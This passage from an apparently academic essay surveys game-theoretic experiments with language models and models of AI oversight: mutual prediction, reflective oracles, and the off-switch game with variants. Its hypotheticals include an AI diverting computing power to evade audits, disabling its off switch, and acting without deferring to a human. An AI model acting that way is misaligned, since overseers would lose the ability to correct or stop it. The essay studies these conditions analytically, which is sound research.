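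Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) got a very different result with chess players. None of their 16 grandmasters stopped the centipede game at the first move. Their subjects also played Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a small number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each can add 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 can win whatever the other does, and working backwards, the same is true of 80, 70 and so on. Many of the chess players solved this game, but how well they did had no systematic connection with how they played the centipede game.

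The two studies disagree about how chess players behave, and nobody has settled why. But Race to 100 tests backward induction separately from beliefs about the opponent, whereas stopping at the first move of a centipede game makes sense only for a player who expects the other to stop soon as well. A grandmaster who passes in the centipede game may therefore be able to reason backwards but doubt that the opponent will.

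Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas each over twenty weekdays. With practice, the first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, as backward induction would suggest, and then its timing levelled off. Around 40% of the players kept cooperating even when this reduced their own payoffs. In a population like that, an optimiser is right to expect that some opponents are committed cooperators.

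### Experiments with language models

Researchers have given language models such games since at least 2023, when Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and its predecessors looked after their own interests well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but were poor at coordinating. In the study closest to the delegation game, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play two versions of a six-move centipede game. Stopping at the first move gives the first player 30 and the second player 10, while stopping at the last move gives the second player 180. If nobody stops, each player gets nothing in one version and half the pot in the other. Under backward induction, the first player stops at the first move in both versions.

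The prompt gave the full payoffs and called the opponent only "the other player". The researchers asked about each move separately, told the model that both sides had passed until then, and measured the probability that it would answer "take". They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most decision points. GPT-5.4 took every time from the third move on. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the even split. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less consistent, and both became less likely to take at the fourth move.

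Play that matches the equilibrium is poor evidence of the reasoning behind it. The first group's play looks like textbook optimisation, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, along with GPT-5.4 Mini, passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23% of the time, while most of the other models passed more than 97% of the time. A model that doesn't understand the game can hardly be solving it by backward induction.

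GPT-5.1 passed at the sixth and last move, giving up 180 points for an even split that gave it fewer. Passing earlier might be a good bet on what the opponent will do, but at the last move the opponent has no choices left to make. GPT-5.1 was therefore either not optimising or optimising something other than its own points. If it was pursuing fairness, for example, the payoffs in the prompt are not its actual payoffs, and the developer has to find those out before it can solve the game.

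Saponara and colleagues also told the models to act on the social preferences of particular human subjects. More generous preferences made the models less likely to take at nearly every move. But in the version that ends with nothing, a player choosing at random matched the human data better than six of the eight models did.

Larger numbers come from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who tested 25 models on 38 games. Many of these were ten-round games in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table gives rates of cooperation for three of the models, pooled over prisoner's dilemmas and other cooperation games:

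| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's pattern to the reputation-building of Kreps and his co-authors, and suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for Claude Opus 4.6. Both readings go beyond what the data support, because these two models faced only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its 57% cooperation rate in the last round probably reflects which opponents it had. The pool also includes games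 in which defecting is not always the better choice.

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop counts against one rival explanation of cooperation. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a solution in which a player follows a general mode of play, such as "cooperate until someone defects", with the same probability throughout the game. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, full cooperation is then stable in any game of three or more rounds, even without any doubt about rationality. But such a player can't defect more in the last round without also defecting more in earlier rounds, whereas Gemini 3 Pro defected more only in the last round.

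Smaller and older models may ignore the end of a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round game in which four players contribute to a common pot. The models contributed more when the prompt left the end of the game open than when it gave a fixed number of rounds, but they did not contribute less when the prompt said a round was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a suitable level of cooperation for the type of game rather than working backwards from its end.

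Prompts can also undermine a test of backward induction. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which had scored models against the backward-induction prediction. The models had cooperated at rates of 89% to 95% over 15 rounds, but their prompts left out when the game would end, so the models had no known last round to reason back from.

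The clearest evidence that language models respond to what they are told about an opponent comes from a one-shot game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If rationality is common knowledge, every player guesses 0. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran 28 models 50 times under each of three descriptions of the other players: humans, AI models, and AI models "like you". Among the 21 models that responded to the difference, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 under both AI descriptions. A model could play this way simply because it expects AI systems to reason better than people, though Kim takes the result as a sign of self-awareness. People seem to share this expectation. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that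 human subjects choose 0 more often against language models than against other people.

Kim's result resembles what Palacios-Huerta and Volij found with students and chess players. It matters for oversight because an AI system might play as backward induction predicts against a copy of itself but quite differently against a human developer it considers less rational. A developer that tests the system only against other AI systems could then misjudge how it would play the delegation game. Nobody has yet published a centipede experiment that varies what a language model is told about its opponent, so it isn't clear whether Kim's result carries over to games with several moves.

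*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected language models' short explanations for nearly 32,000 moves in repeated games. Most of the explanations it examined included a guess about the other player's strategy. However, two language models classified the explanations, and an explanation may not reveal what produced the move.

The experiments give a developer little basis for treating an AI system as a known optimiser. Behaviour differs widely between models, and even between neighbouring versions such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so what a developer learns about one system may not hold for its successor. Points in a prompt are also a weak substitute for whatever a system would pursue if it had real access to a company's servers. Step-by-step reasoning may make models more consistent. In Affonso's data, reasoning versions scored higher on a combined measure of guessing and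 centipede games in all three pairs he compared.

But systems would have to play far more consistently before the theorems about common knowledge applied. Suppose that testing leaves a developer 95% sure that a system would take at the last move, with a 5% chance that it would always hand back. That would be an impressive result for any of these experiments. Yet in the six-move game, if both sides know about the remaining doubt, it is still enough to make a rational developer go on at the first move.

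## Whether optimisers can predict themselves and each other

In the delegation game, each optimiser can predict the other by reasoning back from the last move. When players choose at the same time, there is no last move, and each has to predict a player that is trying to predict it. It isn't obvious that two optimisers can both predict each other correctly in this case.

### Caution in games played once

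Suppose an AI system can comply with a rule or break it, and the developer can inspect the system or not. Neither sees the other's choice. The payoffs are (developer, AI system):

| | Developer doesn't inspect | Developer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| System complies | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| System breaks the rule | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The system gains nothing by breaking the rule, and it loses something if the developer inspects. Suppose also that both players are cautious, meaning they give some probability to every choice that reasoning hasn't ruled out.

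If reasoning rules out an inspection, the system expects no penalty and does equally well by breaking the rule or complying. Reasoning then can't rule out a violation, so the developer may think one likely and inspect, which contradicts the assumption. If reasoning doesn't rule out an inspection, a cautious system gives it some probability and complies. The developer can work this out and so has no reason to inspect, which rules out an inspection after all.

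Larry Samuelson published an impossibility result of this kind in 1992. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden published a stronger one in 1994, which requires at least three players. Both results assume caution as well as common knowledge of rationality. Without caution, the example produces no contradiction, because a system that is certain it won't be inspected can rationally choose either action.

Cubitt and Sugden (2014) later proposed a solution in *Common reasoning in games*. Aumann's models divide strategies into those that players might choose and those that they won't, but leave out the steps by which players discover the division. Cubitt and Sugden model these steps, and allow that reasoning may fail to settle whether a strategy is permissible. They prove that any consistent standard of rationality, cautious or not, can then be common knowledge. In the inspection game, the players can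 leave open whether a violation is permissible, which stops the circular reasoning. The drawback is that the theory doesn't classify every choice.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Players that can't deduce what an opponent will do might still learn it from experience. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games between players that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the best strategy given those beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy its opponent is actually using, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

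It is hard to ensure that each player has considered the strategy its opponent will actually use, because the opponent is also an optimiser and its best strategy depends on its own beliefs. Suppose that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. Each player's best strategy is then of the same kind, so its opponent has considered it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this no longer holds if the players also consider tit-for-tat. A player that has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but none of the strategies considered defects first and then returns to cooperating.

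Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this is a common problem. In many repeated games, if the players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not choose. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the result. It applies to games where no player has an action that is always at least as good as its others, and where a player can guarantee itself more by replying to the opponent's action than by moving first. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as a proof that no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

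- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't, and that only ever chooses actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

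Suppose an AI system diverts computing power through one of two servers every day, and the developer has time to audit only one. The developer gets 1 if it picks the right server, and otherwise the system gets 1. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Suppose also that both follow fixed rules, however complicated, with no randomness. If each learned to predict the other and acted on its predictions, the developer would catch the system almost every day, and the system would escape almost every day. Both cannot happen, so at least one of them must be predicting badly or failing to optimise.

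Tossing a coin each day is a way out only if the optimisers are exactly indifferent between their options, because otherwise they won't randomise. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) consider players that are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose that auditing the second server costs the developer an extra 0.04. The developer is then indifferent only if the system uses the first server with a probability of exactly 48%. At 49%, it should audit the first server every time. The system doesn't know the developer's costs, so it could choose 48% only by luck. But once the developer has a definite best choice, the system can learn to predict it and change servers, and the developer's prediction then fails.

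Foster and Young prove that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. However long they play, the predicted probability of some action is far from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds.

These results are less discouraging for players whose interests overlap. Nachbar's argument requires that players can learn any strategy in the set. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires only that they can learn optimal ones, which is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games. A developer is therefore in a better position with a system that benefits from being understood than with one that benefits from evading audits. Foster and Young's players can only observe each other's actions, whereas a developer can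 also examine a system's code or run a copy of it.

### Programs that read each other

Binmore considered this possibility in 1987 by imagining players as computer programs that exchange their complete code before the game. One program can predict another by running it. But if the developer's auditing program runs the AI system's program, which in turn runs the auditing program to see which server it will pick, neither ever reaches a decision, however fast the computers are. If both programs did finish with correct predictions, the developer and the system would again both have to win.

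Binmore concluded that a machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game, and that perfect rationality is therefore an unattainable ideal. However, the problem is with *mutual* prediction. If a system doesn't try to predict its developer, the developer can run a copy of the system and then choose a reply.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to make mutual prediction consistent. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A reflective oracle $O$ takes a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and reports whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, even if $M$ itself consults the oracle:

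$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Without this exception, a program could make either answer wrong by asking whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. A reflective oracle answers that question yes half the time and no half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

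An optimiser with two actions can choose between them by asking the oracle one question. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The optimiser writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1+u_1-u_0)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. In the auditing game, both players can do this, and the oracle's only consistent answers lead each player to pick each server half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that optimisers of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

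In 2016, Leike and colleagues applied the same device to the grain of truth problem. They consider the set of all strategies that a program can follow with access to a given reflective oracle. This set contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for players whose beliefs cover the whole set. Optimisers can therefore give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide the missing construction and proof. Their players come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games with known payoffs.

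The construction avoids Nachbar's impossibility result because it does not meet his third condition. Its set of strategies includes randomising strategies that no predictable strategy in the set can imitate. It avoids Foster and Young's impossibility result because the players' possible payoffs no longer vary over all the real numbers, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions are worth exactly the same.

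When players don't know what game they are in, optimising may not be enough for them to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats a pattern of three moves and the other always makes the same move, winning only a third of the time. Each is nearly certain that any change would bring it a payoff of 0 forever, so neither experiments and finds out that it is wrong. Players can avoid this by Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Such players approach equilibrium in any computable game, but they sometimes choose actions that aren't the best given their beliefs as a whole, so they are not strictly optimisers.

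These results are far from anything a developer could build. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". No program can compute a reflective oracle, although some are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, but without any indication of how close they are. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, with no bound on how long it takes.

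The hardest assumption to defend is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical but find it hard to justify for human beings. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A developer and an AI system have no obvious equivalent of a shared culture or mind. If a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle also selects one for all the players, so it coordinates them as well as informing them.

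Leike and colleagues note that even with a shared oracle, players who have to learn the game from experience typically don't learn to predict what would happen after histories that never occur. A developer that always stops at 1 in the delegation game gets no evidence about what the AI system would do at 2, however often they play. If the players know the game and one another's strategies from the start, some optimal strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but this assumes the knowledge that the players were supposed to learn.

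### An agent that predicts itself

An optimiser that reasons about its own code can go wrong even when there is no other player. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, call the standard example the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets what it takes. It knows these rules and its own code. Let $A$ be the amount it takes and $U$ the amount it gets. The agent searches for formal proofs of statements of the form

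$$(A=5\Rightarrow U=x)\;\wedge\;(A=10\Rightarrow U=y).$$

It takes $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, and $10 otherwise. This looks safe because $10 is plainly better.

The trouble is that in formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent is going to take $5, every statement of the form "if the agent takes $10, then …" is true, including the statement that it would then get nothing. Let $P$ be the statement above with $x=5$ and $y=0$. The agent ends up proving it as follows:

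1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent's search would reach. The agent then takes $5.
2. It follows that $A=5$ and $U=5$, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because $A=10$ is false.
3. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So $P$ has a proof.

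If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes $5. What it proved is true, but the statement about the $10 is true only because the agent takes $5.

A developer in the delegation game could make the same mistake. If it has proved that it will stop at 1, then "if the developer goes on, the AI system takes" and "if the developer goes on, the AI system hands the work back" are both true in this logical sense, so neither helps it decide. Aumann's model avoids the problem by specifying what each player would do at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. The five-and-ten agent has no such specification and has to derive the consequences of each action from a description of the world that already determines which action it will take.

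The AI system at 2 may actually see the developer go on, and then it needs a rule for revising its beliefs. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent goes wrong before it acts, so nobody observes an unexpected move and a theory of belief revision would not help. The agent needs a better account of what would happen if it took the other action.

Fallenstein and colleagues provide one for an almost identical choice between $20 and $15. Their agent has a separate model of the world that takes the action as an input and returns $15 for the second action, even if the agent will never choose it. But they assume this model instead of deriving it. Such a model is easy to write when the action affects the world in only one place. If the world also contains a copy of the agent, or another player's prediction of it, the modeller has to decide whether the copy or prediction changes with the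 input.

Another repair is to stop the agent from becoming certain of its own choice. Before choosing, it can search for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action if it finds one. If its proof system is consistent, it never finds such a proof. Wyeth and colleagues instead describe an agent that is unsure of its own strategy and predicts its later moves with a mixture that gives every finite sequence of moves a positive probability. Both repairs resemble Selten's trembling hand, which also keeps every move possible.

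### Ismail's argument against superhuman AI

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, derives a surprising conclusion from the limits of mutual prediction. He argues that a superhuman AI system cannot exist if three conditions hold:

- *Access*: a human player can read the system's strategy at any point in any game.
- *Rationality*: the human chooses the best reply to that strategy.
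- *Freedom of the Mind*: the system can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict the human's decisions, even as probabilities.

One player outperforms another if it gets a higher expected payoff when they play a game repeatedly and take each role equally often. Ismail calls a general-purpose system superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average for human players.

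The proof uses a long centipede game. A system that follows backward induction stops at the first move, which earns much less than people typically get, so its strategy is below average. With Ismail's payoffs, the same is true of any system that stops at the first move with a probability above 75%. A superhuman system would therefore have to continue past the first move at least a quarter of the time. But then the human can read when it plans to stop, and stop just before it does. The human gets more than the system in both roles, so the system isn't superhuman.

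The delegation game, extended to ten moves on the same pattern, shows how much depends on the definition. The table gives total payoffs when the system plays once in each role against a human who reads its plan and replies optimally:

| System's plan | System's total | Human's total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Stop only at its own last move | 13 | 17 |
| Never stop | 17 | 21 |

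The human outperforms the system in the last two rows, yet the system gets 13 or 17 times as much as in the first row. A system that wants a high payoff should choose the last plan, even though the human gets more. Finishing behind an opponent shows weakness in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in a game where both can gain. The proof fails without the requirement that nobody ever outperform the system.

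Another problem with the expert requirement is that experts judge a strategy by how it would do among ordinary people, but the system is playing against someone who can read its plan. A sensible system might stop at once against such an opponent and continue longer against everyone else. Ismail acknowledges that the definition is partly subjective and open to discussion.

The ban on prediction is also hard to combine with the other premises. If the system knows that the human can read its plan and will reply optimally, it can work out the reply without access to the human's brain. The human could reply differently, but that would violate the premise of rationality. In the table, knowing the human's reply lets the system choose the best plan for itself, though that plan does not put it ahead of the human. The premise of access is demanding as well, because the human has to know what the system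 will do in every game, and reading its code is not enough to know that.

Ismail supports the ban with a companion theorem in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (2022), which claims that players can't in general all know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct. One of his examples has the structure of the earlier game with work plans A and B, in which both players want to match but the developer prefers B and the system prefers A. Ismail reasons that a developer who knows that the system's belief is correct should choose B, since the system will foresee this and choose B too. By the same reasoning, the system should choose A, so the two conclusions can't both be right.

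This treats "the system's belief is correct" as if it meant "the system's belief would be correct whatever the developer chose". If both choose B and expect each other to, both are optimising and both beliefs are correct. They can know all this without contradiction, as long as neither assumes that the other's prediction would change with its own choice. Dekel and Gul warned against the same mistake in discussing the prisoner's dilemma. Ismail finds no conflict in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a player that expects the opponent to foresee its choice picks the strategy with the best worst case, and two such strategies are best replies to each other.

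Ismail recommends strict regulation of digital copies of human brains and wide access to AI research. There may be good reasons for either policy, but this theorem adds little support for either, because a system can fail his test just by accepting a larger payoff for itself when the human gets an even larger one.

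## Models in which an AI system can defer to a human

The AI system in the delegation game has its own goals, and it takes because doing so serves them. In another family of models, the system wants only what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It has no reason to work against the human, but it may still think it knows better. Whether it would let the human overrule it or switch it off depends largely on how rational it believes the human to be.

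### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to two moves. First, an AI system considering an action can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the system off.

The system's payoff equals the human's. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, and let switching the system off be worth 0. The human knows $U$ but can't simply write her preferences down for the system, which has only a probability distribution over $U$.

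A rational human lets the action go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the system off. Deferring therefore gets the better outcome in every case, while a system that doesn't ask has to settle on one choice for all cases:

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(E[U],0).$$

Deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the system thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

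Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| AI system's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability $e$ | $10(1-e)$ | $-10e$ | $6-10e$ |

Deferring beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4, which is also how often the system would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the system defers exactly when the human makes fewer mistakes than the system would make alone. A system that is 99% sure the action is good will therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

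Uncertainty about $U$ gives the system a reason to defer only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the system off while it waited, waiting would be worth only 1.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $U$ is the action's value to her and $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. A human who errs 40% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err less than 2% of the time when they are 100. This assumption favours deferring in the cases that matter most, and it will often be false. They give the counterexample of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, where the stakes are high but nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

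A designer might try to get the system to defer more by making it less sure of the human's preferences than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it made the system less useful, especially when the system had many actions to choose from.

### Which beliefs the argument needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't separate the layers of knowledge in their theorem, but forward knowledge of rationality makes it easy to do so. The human, who moves last, only has to choose rationally, and the AI system has to be rational and know that she is. (Balkenborg and Winter proved their result for games with perfect information, whereas this system doesn't know what the action is worth. With only one later mover, the same reasoning applies.)

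The condition doesn't depend on what the human believes about the AI system. When the system proposes an action, she knows what the action is worth, so her best choice is the same even if she thinks it is broken, hostile or choosing at random. In Reny's terms, her decision point isn't relevant, so a surprising proposal can't upset her reasoning as the developer's first move upsets the AI system's reasoning in the delegation game.

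By the $6-10e$ calculation, the system doesn't even have to know that the human is rational, as long as it thinks she errs less than 40% of the time.

The theorem needs little mutual knowledge because it makes strong assumptions about payoffs and information. The human must know the action's value, and asking her must carry no penalty. In the example, the system would still defer if asking carried a penalty of up to 4 points. But if it were 99% sure that the action was good, asking would gain only 0.1 points, and even a small penalty would outweigh that gain. The system must also have no stake of its own. If the action were worth over 10 points more to the system than to the human, the system would want to go ahead even when the action was bad for her, so it would not defer.

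### Human error and misleading answers

A game with a human who errs is not strictly a game between rational players. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) instead model a human who errs with probability $e$ as a rational human who, with probability $e$, wants the opposite of what is good for her. She makes the same choices, so deferring is still worth $6-10e$. Both players are now rational by definition, and the system is uncertain about what the human wants.

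This model also allows the error rate to depend on whether the action is good or bad. If the human blocks a good action with probability $e_+$ and lets a bad one through with probability $e_-$, deferring is worth

$$6(1-e_+)-4e_-.$$

A human who blocks every bad action can also block almost two thirds of the good ones before acting becomes better for the system than deferring. Deferring to a human who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting.

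As before, the system needs beliefs only about the human's single choice, and she needs none about the system. The replacement works because she has only two options, so wanting the opposite leads to the same choice as making a mistake. With three options, she could make more than one wrong choice.

The system may not defer even if it is completely confident that the human is rational. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies three further premises: the system maximises expected utility, it is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it learns what the human actually prefers.

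His main example is about the last premise. An AI assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reveals her true preference, asking has an expected value of $0.9\times45=40.5$. But if the answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, because communication is noisy or because Alice hides what she wants, the expected value of asking falls to $40.5-41\varepsilon$. Rob therefore books without asking once $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

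The arithmetic is the same as for human error, but here Alice may be perfectly rational, and Rob may know it. The example also shows the difference between learning Alice's answer and deferring to it. At $\varepsilon=2\%$, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so hearing her answer would do it no harm, but having to follow her answer would make it worse off.

The other two premises concern the system's own reasoning. Neth points out that a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, and a system that isn't certain it will update correctly may have good reason to turn down free information.

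One reply is that a system should go ahead if it has good reason to think the human's answer is wrong. Neth accepts that this is rational from the system's point of view, but says that it can look very bad from ours if the system started with strange beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This is a more serious problem than the 1.2% threshold, which is so low only because Rob is already 90% sure of the answer and has much more to gain than to lose. In the earlier example, the system would stop deferring only if the error rate reached 40%.

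### When the human has to interpret the AI system's choice

In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the system knows. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI system doesn't. The system knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the shared payoffs if the code runs:

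| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always defers, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The system can instead run legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and ask only about modern code. If the human responds as before, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best possible pair of plans. A system that shares the human's goals and knows that she is rational therefore acts without asking her half the time.

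This changes what the human needs to believe. Under the best pair of plans, a proposal means that the code is modern. If she thought it meant legacy code, she would accept on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, and the average would fall to −0.75. Both would then be better off if the system never ran anything.

Her mistake could be rational, because the game has another equilibrium in which a proposal does mean legacy code. In that equilibrium, the system asks only about legacy code, and the human accepts only on version 1.0. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan, but the average payoff is only 0.75. The human cannot work out which of the two equilibria she is in from common knowledge of rationality. Garber and colleagues assume that the game's structure is common knowledge and study the best pairs of plans, but this does not explain how the players come to expect the same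 pair. At her one decision point, the human needs a correct belief about a player that has already moved, which forward knowledge of rationality does not provide.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the system can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never has to defer if it knows everything the human knows. In some games, the system defers less in the best pair of plans when the human has more information or the system has less. Limited communication between them can have the same effect.

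In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human also moves before the AI system. She gives examples of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and the system uses them to estimate her utility function. The system then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The human chooses with some random error, which matters most when two options are almost equally good.

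*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three authors, summarises what they proved. If the human is rational, the system always stays under her supervision. If she makes errors, it can be relied on to stay under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility function instead of using a single best estimate. In variants where she can choose what to report, she has no incentive to lie.

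Here the assumptions about rationality have to hold at three decision points. The human has to anticipate how the system will use her report when she decides what to include. The system has to anticipate her final decision, as in the original game. It also has to believe that she chose more or less rationally in her examples, since otherwise it could learn little about her utility from them. This last belief is about an earlier move, as in the file example. Benavoli and colleagues meet all three requirements by assuming that the distributions of tastes and errors are common knowledge.

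Their second paper adds that a human can look irrational when she isn't. If she must choose between two options she cannot compare, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she can rank all options will count the reversal as an error, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

### Several systems and simultaneous moves

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two AI systems that move at the same time. Each picks one of two actions or asks the human to pick for it. The human follows a fixed rule and does not reason about the systems.

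If neither system's best action depends on what the other does, the results resemble the original game. Both systems ask when they are unsure enough about the payoffs and confident enough in the human. If the systems suspect that their interests may conflict, a system may instead ask less as the human becomes more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this result, which they call counterintuitive, by computing equilibria. A more rational human changes both how useful it is to ask and what the other system does, so the overall effect may not favour asking.

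In a second game, one system defends a network against an attacker, and only the defender can ask a human for advice. The human sees the attacker's move before answering. If the defender is certain that the human is rational and on its side, it will ask whenever it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. If the human's answers are random, asking is never better than acting without advice.

Neither game requires the human to have beliefs about the systems. In the first game, the two systems choose simultaneously and have to predict each other's choices. The earlier results on mutual prediction showed that knowing the other is rational may not be enough for this. In the second game, the defender needs some expectation about the attacker's move, but the attacker doesn't have to be rational.

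*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI player and a human who move simultaneously at each of many steps. At each step, a trained system proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask", and the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the AI player asks and she oversees at the same step. Overman and Bayati rule out intervention when the AI player plays because they want to model systems so autonomous that forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

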